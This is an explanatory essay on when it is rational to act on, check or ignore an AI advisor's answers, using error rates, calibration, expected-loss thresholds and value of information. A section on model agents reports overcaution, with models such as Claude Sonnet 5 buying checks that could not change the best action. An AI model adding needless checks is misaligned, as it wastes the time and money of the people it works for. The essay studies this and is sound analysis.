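# When It Is Rational to Rely on a Partly Reliable AI Advisor

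## What it means to rely on an advisor whose errors cannot be located

An AI advisor is a computer system that answers a person's question or recommends an action, leaving the person to decide what to do. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Relying on it means acting on its answer without working the matter out independently. People rely on doctors, reference books and measuring instruments in much the same way, and these are also sometimes wrong. The difficulty starts when a user knows roughly how often the advisor is wrong but not which answers are wrong.

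Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 answers, and 100 are wrong. Its error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong on a stated kind of question, is 10%. The user knows this rate but knows nothing else that would help identify the wrong answers. They are no shorter or more hesitant than the right ones, and they don't cluster in any topic.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the available information supports a claim, such as 0.5 for heads on a fair coin. The probabilities that each of the 1,000 answers is right must add up to the expected number of right answers, which the user knows is 900. The user has no information favouring one answer over another, so each answer, including number 412, has a probability of 900/1,000, or 90%. This figure describes the user's information. Answer 412 is already either right or wrong, and a specialist might see which at a glance.

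### Acting on each answer while knowing that some are false

The user therefore has good reason to believe each answer but is certain that 100 of them are false. Philosophers have debated this position for decades. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) described an author who believes every statement in a new book but also believes that the book contains mistakes, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Both attitudes seem sensible, but the author's beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief is rational on its own but the whole set is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some individually rational beliefs to make the set rational.

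Henry Kyburg had made a similar point in 1961 with a lottery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99% probable will believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. Kyburg's solution was to reject the rule that a person who rationally believes two claims separately is committed to believing them together. Critics find this too permissive, because if beliefs that cannot all be true are acceptable, it is hard to see why any paradox needs solving.

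A user who only has to act can leave that dispute open. The user can consistently assign a 90% probability to each of the 1,000 answers and 0% to the claim that all of them are right. The contradiction appears only when the user rounds a high probability up to plain belief. In practice, though, being confident in each answer does not justify being equally confident in several together. If a plan works only when ten answers picked at random from the batch are all right, the chance that they are is about 35% (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Someone who would act on any one of the ten separately may have good reason to reject the plan.

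### Rational decisions and correct ones

Suppose the user acts on answer 412, and it turns out to be one of the 100 wrong answers. The outcome is bad, but the user had the same grounds for accepting 412 as for accepting answer 411, which was right. If it was reasonable to accept 411, it was also reasonable to accept 412.

Decision theorists regard it as elementary that a decision should not be judged by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote Ward Edwards's remark that a decision is "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds, and test whether people judge decisions that way. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but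 kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were the same. Participants in the research who were asked about it thought that outcomes should not count, but still let them affect their ratings. The sample of twenty was small, but a pre-registered replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the bias.

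People can legitimately use outcomes to learn about the odds. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. Draws from an unfamiliar deck reveal something about its share of red cards, while draws from an ordinary deck, with each card put back, reveal nothing new. Similarly, a wrong answer helps a user who is unsure of the advisor's error rate to estimate it, but should not change the view of a user who already knows that the rate is 10%.

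A rational decision has the lowest expected loss given what the user knows at the time. Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 is an expected loss of $5. Whether a 90% chance of being right is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much time or money a check would take.

### Signals, calibration and discrimination

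The user's position improves once there is a signal, which is anything observable about a question or an answer that changes the probability that the answer is right. A hedge such as "I think" can be an imperfect signal. Suppose now that 200 of the 1,000 answers contain a hedge, and that 60 of those 200 are wrong. A hedged answer is then right 70% of the time. The other 800 answers contain the remaining 40 errors, so an answer without a hedge is right 95% of the time.

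Many advisors also attach a confidence figure to each answer, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Confidence figures are calibrated when they match the actual frequencies, so that answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking; the hedges in the example reach 0.72.

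An advisor that gives 90% confidence to each of the original 1,000 answers is perfectly calibrated, because 900 of them are right. Its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence ratings don't help a user find the errors. If an advisor instead gave 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, it would be poorly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify every error.

Real systems can be badly calibrated. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to match three written answers to their authors. Three of the models did about as well as random matching while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported average confidence of only 67%. On this one narrow task, a user who relied on the models' reported confidence would have trusted the three worst models more than the best one.

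### Where the question comes from

The philosophical version of this problem is as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the problem in response to John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind". Goldman argued that a novice can gather evidence about the speaker. For example, a sophisticated mathematical claim deserves more credit from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old. Similarly, a listener with closed eyes may believe a bystander's description of passing cars until the listener looks and sees that the bystander is blindfolded. Such evidence helps a good deal in choosing an advisor, but much less in finding the particular statements that a generally reliable advisor gets wrong, which is the problem with the 1,000 answers.

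Engineers studied reliance on automation through cockpits, control rooms and alarms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning relying on it too much and failing to monitor it, from disuse, meaning neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. When it is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm can be false most of the times it sounds, and operators then learn to ignore it.

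Psychologists study advice using a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which one person, the judge, receives advice and makes the final decision. Researchers have since put an AI in the advisor's place. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Reliance is usually defined as appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance.

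This definition conflates the rational decision with the correct one. Under this definition, a user who accepts all 1,000 answers over-relies 100 times, even if nobody with the same information could have done better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this leads to a contradiction. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural interpretation is that they followed the AI too rarely. But researchers who apply the usual definition often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on the AI too much.

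Guo and colleagues judge reliance against a rational decision-maker who sees the same signals and knows how informative they are, rather than against the correct answer. They measure how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. Over-reliance means doing so more often than the rational decision-maker would, and under-reliance means doing so less often. A person can also follow the AI the right number of times but on the wrong occasions, which Guo and colleagues count separately as discrimination loss. If nothing, including the user's own opinion, helps tell which of the 1,000 answers are more likely to be wrong, every choice of occasions is equally good and the expected discrimination loss is zero. The newer definition seems clearly better for judging whether reliance was rational, but it is harder to apply because it requires an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker would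 have done, while an experimenter can count the older measure directly from the results.

### What is particular to language models

People who are guessing often hesitate, but language models show fewer signs that an answer may be wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that hallucinated answers, which are plausible but false, can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct ones.

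In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how well the wording of an answer reveals an error. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without its key reference. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. Of their answers to the rest, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it.

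Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a user who watched for hesitant wording would have missed most of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging was a weak predictor of error, with an AUROC of only 0.56. These models erred far more often than one time in ten, and stronger models may differ in both how often they are wrong and how they hedge.

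Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's small on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* and got much the same result with a wider set of cues. They trained a classifier to separate right from wrong among 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence, using 15 features visible to the user, including length, readability and stated confidence. The classifier's AUROC was 0.55. Asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers worked considerably better. So "nothing marks the wrong ones" fairly describes a single answer on the screen, but it is too pessimistic about what a user could find out with more effort. Repetition can still miss errors, because Wu and Xiao (2026) found in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* that when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning and the model does not see the definition, it often repeats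 the same wrong answer.

Language models are also uneven: a model can answer one question well and fail on another that looks almost the same to the user. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a small calculation to explain why an average score can then mislead. If a bridge has equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span length they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the model's gaps in knowledge are like the long spans, users meet its weak spots more often than a count of the gaps suggests. This argument is theoretical and assumes that users' questions are spread evenly over the range of possible questions. A test that draws its questions the way users do would not have this problem.

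The unevenness is easy to observe. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the models got 57% of specialist questions wrong and 34% of general ones. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 problems into 4,473 tests by rewording them, adding irrelevant material and making other changes of increasing severity. The models tolerated more of some kinds of change than of others before they failed. All four were weak on conflicting instructions and on questions with an impossible premise.

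An overall error rate of 10% can hide differences in reliability between groups of questions. Suppose the advisor errs on 2% of one half of the 1,000 questions and 18% of the other, for a total of 100 errors. A user who cannot tell which half a question belongs to should still give each answer a 90% chance of being correct. If the user can tell, those chances should be 98% for the first half and 82% for the second, and it may be reasonable to act on answers from the first half while checking those from the second.

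## Choosing between accepting, checking and deciding alone

A user who receives an answer can accept it, check it first, or ignore it and do the task alone. The choice between accepting and checking depends on four numbers. Let *e* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *c* the time or money a check takes, and *d* the share of errors that a check finds and corrects. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes.

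Accepting has an expected loss of *eL*. Checking always adds a loss of *c* and misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so its expected loss is *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is better when *c* < *edL*, meaning that it adds less loss than it prevents on average. Dividing by *dL* gives a break-even error rate of *c*/(*dL*). The user should check answers that are more likely than this to be wrong and accept the rest.

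The advisor that gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong has an error rate of 10%. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer loses the user 100 units of value, and that a check uses 5 units and corrects 80% of errors. Accepting then loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 units per answer on average, while checking loses 5 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 7. Working alone, the user is wrong 20% of the time and spends effort worth 20 units, for an average loss of 0.2 × 100 + 20 = 40. The user should therefore check. Checking is better than accepting whenever the advisor's error rate is above 5/(0.8 × 100) = 6.25%.

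The best choice depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer caused a loss of only 50, the break-even error rate would be 12.5% and the user should accept every answer. If the loss were 1,000, the rate would be 0.625%, and the user should check even an advisor that errs once in a hundred answers.

Doctors have a similar rule called the therapeutic threshold, which is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. Pauker and Kassirer described it in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to find this threshold for tuberculosis. Calculations mostly put it at 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that physicians count a death caused by unnecessary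 treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. In one of the studies, adding financial cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. So a user's intuition about when to check could be far from the calculated rate, although the calculation might also omit something the user cares about.

### False alarms and repairs

The rule so far assumes that checking a right answer does no harm, but checkers sometimes reject right answers. If they reject a share *f* of them, with a loss of *K* each time, checking adds an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*fK*, and the break-even error rate rises to (*c* + *fK*)/(*dL* + *fK*).

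The worst kind of false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so that *K* = *L*. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 2% would then add 1.8 to the cost of checking, for a total of 8.8. If the rate were above about 3.3%, the user would do better to accept everything unchecked. Because there are nine right answers for every wrong one, a fairly small tendency to "correct" right answers can cancel the benefit of catching most of the errors.

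A checker can usually make fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experienced teachers an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after replacing some with scores that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. The teachers knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. Their agreement ratings separated the 26 usable planted errors from 80 correct scores with an AUROC of 0.77. A teacher who rejected a score at the slightest doubt would catch more errors but also reject more correct scores. The rule therefore has to use values of *d* and *f* measured at the same level of strictness.

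Correcting an error also takes work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has to redo the task after finding an error. Suppose the check in the running example only revealed that an answer was wrong, and the user had to replace it at the usual cost of 40. Checking would then cost 5 for the check, 0.1 × 0.8 × 40 = 3.2 for the replacements and 2 for the missed errors, a total of 10.2. Accepting costs 10, so checking would no longer be worthwhile. A check that supplies the right answer, such as looking up a figure in its source, is worth considerably more than one that only shows the answer is wrong.

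Huang and colleagues focus mainly on cases where the worker and the employer face different losses. If the employee in the running example bore only half the loss from an error, accepting would cost the employee 5 and checking 6. Even a diligent employee with an accurate view of the AI would then rationally stop checking, while the employer, who bears the full loss, would prefer the check. In the model, a slight change in a worker's skill at spotting errors can also switch the best policy abruptly from checking everything to checking nothing.

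### When to do the task alone

Deciding alone is the worst option in the running example because the user makes twice as many errors as the AI and spends more effort. Even if the AI's answer were known to be wrong, checking it would give a lower expected loss, including effort (5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25), than deciding alone (40). The order can reverse on an easy task. If the user could do the job with effort worth 3 and an error rate of 2%, deciding alone would give an expected loss of only 5 (3 + 0.02 × 100), less than either accepting or checking.

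Sometimes no separate check exists, and the user either takes the answer or does the work. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, set out this accept-or-solve problem, which is the origin of the formulation used here. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses *β*, while solving the task costs an extra *λ* in effort. If the person solves correctly with probability *a*, accepting is at least as good whenever the AI's probability of being right is at least

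*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

The term 1 + *β* is the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision, which is *L* in the running example. If the user alone is right 80% of the time (*a* = 0.8) and the effort is worth a fifth of that difference, the threshold is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The user should then accept any answer with at least a 60% chance of being right, because the effort saved makes up for the extra errors.

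Bansal and colleagues used the model to argue that the most accurate AI is not always the best one to work with. When the AI's confidence falls below the threshold, the person does the task anyway, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't help. A developer could give up some of that accuracy to get more answers that the person can safely accept. They tested this by training classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility. On hospital mortality data, a simple classifier lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy while expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the utility calculated from actual outcomes fell from 0.8 to 0.765, and they found similar mismatches on other data. The case for training AI systems this way is therefore weaker than the case for the threshold itself, which is sound if the AI's confidence is calibrated and the person is equally accurate on every case, as the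 model assumes.

### Without a signal, treat every answer alike

If nothing distinguishes the answers, the user should do the same thing with each of them. The cost of randomly mixing two policies lies between their separate costs, so the mixture can never beat the better policy. In the running example, accepting costs 10 per answer and checking costs 7, so checking a random half of the answers costs (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5 per answer, which is worse than checking them all. Spot checks can still be useful for learning the error rate, which the next section covers.

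The same holds for choosing between the AI's answer and one's own. Guo and colleagues' baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. A rational decision-maker needs a signal to improve on that baseline.

People often try to do better than always following the AI, even when they have no way to tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose that when the user and the AI disagree, the AI is right 80% of the time and the user is right the other 20%. Always following the AI gives the right answer in 80% of disagreements. A user might instead follow it in a random 80% of them, to match how often it is right. The user then follows the AI when it is right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and overrules it when it is wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total of 68% right answers. Over 1,000 disagreements, this produces about 120 more errors than always following the AI.

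Psychologists call this probability matching. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid people to guess which of two shapes would bring a reward. One shape did so in a random 70% of trials. Always choosing that shape would win 70% of the time, while choosing each shape as often as it brought the reward would win 58%. After 180 trials of practice, only 5 of 20 people consistently chose the better shape over the last 60. With three shapes, 12 of 20 consistently chose the best one. A longer version of the experiment gave similar results. Baboons chose the best shape almost every time in both tasks.

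Saldana and colleagues think that people were searching for a pattern in the rewards and gave up sooner when three shapes made the search harder. The same explanation seems plausible for some reliance on AI. A user who occasionally overrules the advisor may be trying to guess where it errs, which helps only if the user has some information that predicts the errors.

Users' confidence in their own answers can help them decide whether to accept an AI's advice. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who disagree with the AI are most accurate if they switch to its answer when their confidence in their original choice is below a fixed cutoff, and otherwise keep that choice. If an employer penalises visible reliance on AI, workers rationally lower the cutoff and keep some answers when switching would have been more accurate.

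The case against matching has an exception when people compete for a shared prize. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (Alpern and Broom, 2026) considers searchers who see the same unreliable pointer and race to a treasure at the end of one of several roads. The first to arrive split the prize. Following the pointer gives a searcher the best chance of finding the treasure, but it means sharing with everyone else who followed it. With five searchers, four roads and a pointer that is right 75% of the time, each searcher should follow it with a probability of 78% if the others do the same. As the number of searchers grows, this probability approaches the pointer's reliability, so matching becomes rational. The result might matter to investors acting on the same tip, but not to a user whose payoff is the same however many other people act on the answer.

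### What a signal is worth

Now suppose that a free signal flags 200 of the 1,000 answers, and that 70 of the 100 errors are among them. A flagged answer has a 35% chance of being wrong. The other 800 answers contain 30 errors, a rate of 3.75%. If the user's own error rate is the same for both groups, the average cost per answer is:

| Group | Error rate | Accept | Check | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
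| All 1,000 answers, no flag | 10% | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| 200 flagged | 35% | 35 | 12 | 40 |
| 800 unflagged | 3.75% | 3.75 | 5.75 | 40 |

The user should check the flagged answers and accept the others. This costs (200 × 12 + 800 × 3.75)/1,000 = 5.4 per answer, compared with 7 for checking everything. The flag therefore saves 1.6 per answer, so the user should be willing to pay up to 1,600 for it over the whole batch. This policy lets through 44 errors instead of 20, but avoiding 800 checks saves more than the 24 extra errors cost.

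Decision theorists call this the value of information. It is the best expected cost without the signal minus the best expected cost with it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, note that it can never be negative for someone who uses the signal optimally, because that person could always ignore it. It also can't exceed the value of a perfect signal. In the running example, a perfect signal would let the user accept the 900 right answers at no cost and check the 100 wrong ones at 25 each, for a total of 2,500, or an average of 2.5 per answer. That total is 4,500 less than the best the user can do without a signal, so no signal about these answers can be worth more than 4,500.

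A signal has value only if it changes what the user does. Suppose a weaker flag marks 200 answers containing 40 errors. Flagged answers are then wrong 20% of the time and unflagged ones 7.5%, so the flag is informative, with an AUROC of about 0.61. But it has no value, because both rates are above the 6.25% threshold for checking and the user should check every answer with or without it. Even the good flag has no value if the user can't check, because accepting a flagged answer at 35 is still better than deciding alone at 40.

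The same condition applies to medical tests. In an example from *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, one patient is so likely to have tuberculosis that treatment would still be the right choice after a negative result, so the doctor should treat without testing. Another patient may be so unlikely to have the disease that even a positive result would not justify treatment. A test is useful between these extremes, and the width of that range depends on the stakes. de Rooij and colleagues report one estimate, based on doctors' choices in hypothetical cases, for hospital patients who have HIV and may have tuberculosis outside the brain. For stable patients, a test was potentially useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, the range was 0.08% to 23%, because delaying treatment is more dangerous for them.

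*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) formalizes this choice for AI agents. An agent can act on a remembered fact, refrain from acting, or pay for a test of the fact that may be imperfect. If an error would do little enough harm, the agent should act even after a bad test result. If the harm would be great enough, it should refrain even after a good result, unless the test is perfect. The test is worth paying for only when the harm falls between these levels and the test's benefit exceeds its fee.

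The value of a signal also depends on what the user already knows. A second flag that fires on the same 200 answers as the first adds nothing for someone who has the first. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of an AI's information as the reduction in loss beyond what the person's own information makes possible. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much the extra signal could improve the decisions a person or AI already makes. An accurate signal can score close to zero on either measure. A later section covers the value of real signals, including the confidence that models report.

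### What checks cost and how many errors they find

The running example sets *d* at 0.8, but measured values vary a lot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. With *d* = 0.71, checking in the running example would cost 7.9 and still be worthwhile. With *d* = 0.3, it would cost 12, more than accepting. These estimates are generous because Litvak did not measure false alarms. The errors were also in papers written by people, so a tool might do better or worse on AI output.

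Together the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows, for chains of AI agents, that whether to pay for a stronger check is a separate decision with the same structure. The extra cost must be less than the extra loss prevented. In the running example, raising *d* from 0.71 to 0.93 would reduce the average loss by 0.1 × 0.22 × 100 = 2.2 on an ordinary answer and by 7.7 on a flagged one. If the additional systems cost 4 per answer, they are worth running only on flagged answers.

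All seven errors that escaped every system were omissions, places where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to notice that something is missing. This is a problem for any single value of *d*, because if the errors that a check misses also cause the largest losses, the check prevents less loss than its catch rate suggests.

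Human review of AI-written notes can still be very effective. *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In another comparison, the software took about a minute to draft a note from a 15-minute consultation, so checking a draft can take longer than producing it.

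Reviewers sometimes miss even plain fabrications. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the fabrication, but the least experienced one left it in. The omissions were probably less serious, since the same physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote those notes by hand.

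Doctors vary widely in how much they correct AI-generated notes. In a survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of users found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. About half thought the errors were minor or insignificant. Both habits could be rational if the stakes differ between doctors' notes, but the survey doesn't show whether that explains the difference.

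How hard it is to check an answer also depends on where the user is. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. They point out that expensive mobile data and scarce local reference material make verification slower and harder. They did not measure how long it took, but harder checking means a higher *c*, which raises the break-even error rate, so it may be rational for some of these users to accept more errors.

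Checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, it said that frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times, however accurate the model becomes. The GDPval paper's figure, which also includes the time spent redoing failed outputs, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

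Lijo also models a user who can choose how long to check. The chance of finding an existing error rises quickly at first and then levels off, so the user should stop once another minute of checking would prevent less loss than the minute is worth. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if the error rate is above about 0.85%. The user should check each output for about 12 minutes if the AI errs on 10% of tasks, and for less than a minute if it errs on 1%.

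In both cases, 0.85% of final outputs still contain an error. A better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so reliable that the user should stop checking. This result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Under other shapes, the share of missed errors changes with the AI's error rate. Misjudging the error rate probably matters more in practice. If the AI errs on 10% of tasks, a user who thinks the rate is 1% saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

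### Do language models know when a check pays?

Language models increasingly receive work from people and other models and have to decide whether to check it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations with unreliable partners. The instructions stated the relevant probabilities and costs, so the best action could be calculated exactly.

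In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and not testing was best in the other 32. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all 74. Across all seven models, buying an unnecessary test was much more common (108 of 224 opportunities) than skipping a worthwhile one (21 of 294). Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where not testing was best, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26.

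Some of these tests were close to being useful, but 61 of the 108 would not have helped even if they had been free, because the model would have learned more about its partner without any change in the best next step. In another scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only 0.046.

Excess caution explains only part of these models' behaviour. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move was to accept a slightly higher immediate cost, because the outcome would reveal how good a partner was. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the immediate saving in 14 of them. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the model could buy similar information as an explicit audit, and it bought the audit every time. It seems to have accounted for the value of information when it was labelled as a check, but not when it came from ordinary work.

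Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, and real partners do not come with a list of probabilities. Still, the failures are informative because the models had the numbers they needed. In 24 specialised scenarios, the researchers also supplied the exact updated probabilities at each step. This corrected some decisions but introduced errors in others. GPT-6 Luna fixed four of its six errors and made three new ones.

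Lijo ran a smaller experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs drafted by another AI against company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it checked either everything or almost nothing, and switched near the rate at which checking and not checking had the same expected loss under its instructions. This is close to what the expected-loss rule recommends. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

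## Finding the error rate that applies to your question

The running example sets the error rate at 10%, but a real user has to find the rate. Most users would start with a published test.

### What published tests report

In 2026, published error rates for well-known models range from a few percent to more than half. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its figures imply that it got only about 59% of the questions right but less than 5% wrong, because it declined far more often.

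A user who already has an answer from an AI needs to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, that share was about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Carbon. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4%, the lowest, does not mean that 4% of its answers were wrong.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages named by five mostly smaller or older models did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package named but the lowest per response (2.2%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. On financial questions, major models failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*).

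The error rate also depends on whether you count claims or whole responses. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, Aigazine reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The prompts imitated ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Someone who acts on a whole response should use the 5.8% figure.

### Why a published rate seldom fits

Test makers often pick questions because models fail on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests do not represent average use. A general test can instead understate the error rate for questions in an area where models are weak. On the Arabic questions in *HalluScore* (2026), which target known weaknesses, Claude Sonnet made factual errors 36% of the time and three other models more than 80%. Test makers can also change a test's difficulty,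 as Artificial Analysis did when it removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell, although the models were the same.

Users also word their questions differently. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer describe their cases in lay terms and often start from popular misconceptions, which a model may accept and build on. The paper does not measure the effect, but *HalluScore* found that confusing wording and false premises caused errors in every model it tested. However, an audit covered in a later section traced many recorded errors to faulty labels in the test rather than to the AI.

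A model update can improve accuracy and still produce more wrong answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also attempted more of the questions it could not answer. By its figures, wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to 24%. A user who saw only the accuracy figure would wrongly expect fewer errors from the new model.

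Retraining can change much more than that. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small open models to predict which questions they could solve. The simplest method left the models with about a third of their original performance in mathematics, on average, so a list of the questions a model could solve before this training was no longer accurate. Across the industry, models usually improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. An error rate measured a year ago may be far too high today.

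### One question, many classes

Even a perfect set of published error rates would leave a problem that the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. These statistics can both be true, but they support opposite decisions for an English person with tuberculosis. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone do not determine which class to use.

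A tenant in Wales who asks a chatbot about notice periods has the same difficulty. The question is factual and legal, concerns a rule that differs between parts of the UK, and may rest on a mistaken premise. The chatbot may have a different error rate for each of these kinds of question.

Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible but incomplete, because narrower classes contain fewer cases, and two equally narrow classes can have different rates with no data on the cases that belong to both, as in Venn's example. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face the problem too. Alan Hájek has argued that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of it, because a probability always depends on which facts about the case you consider.

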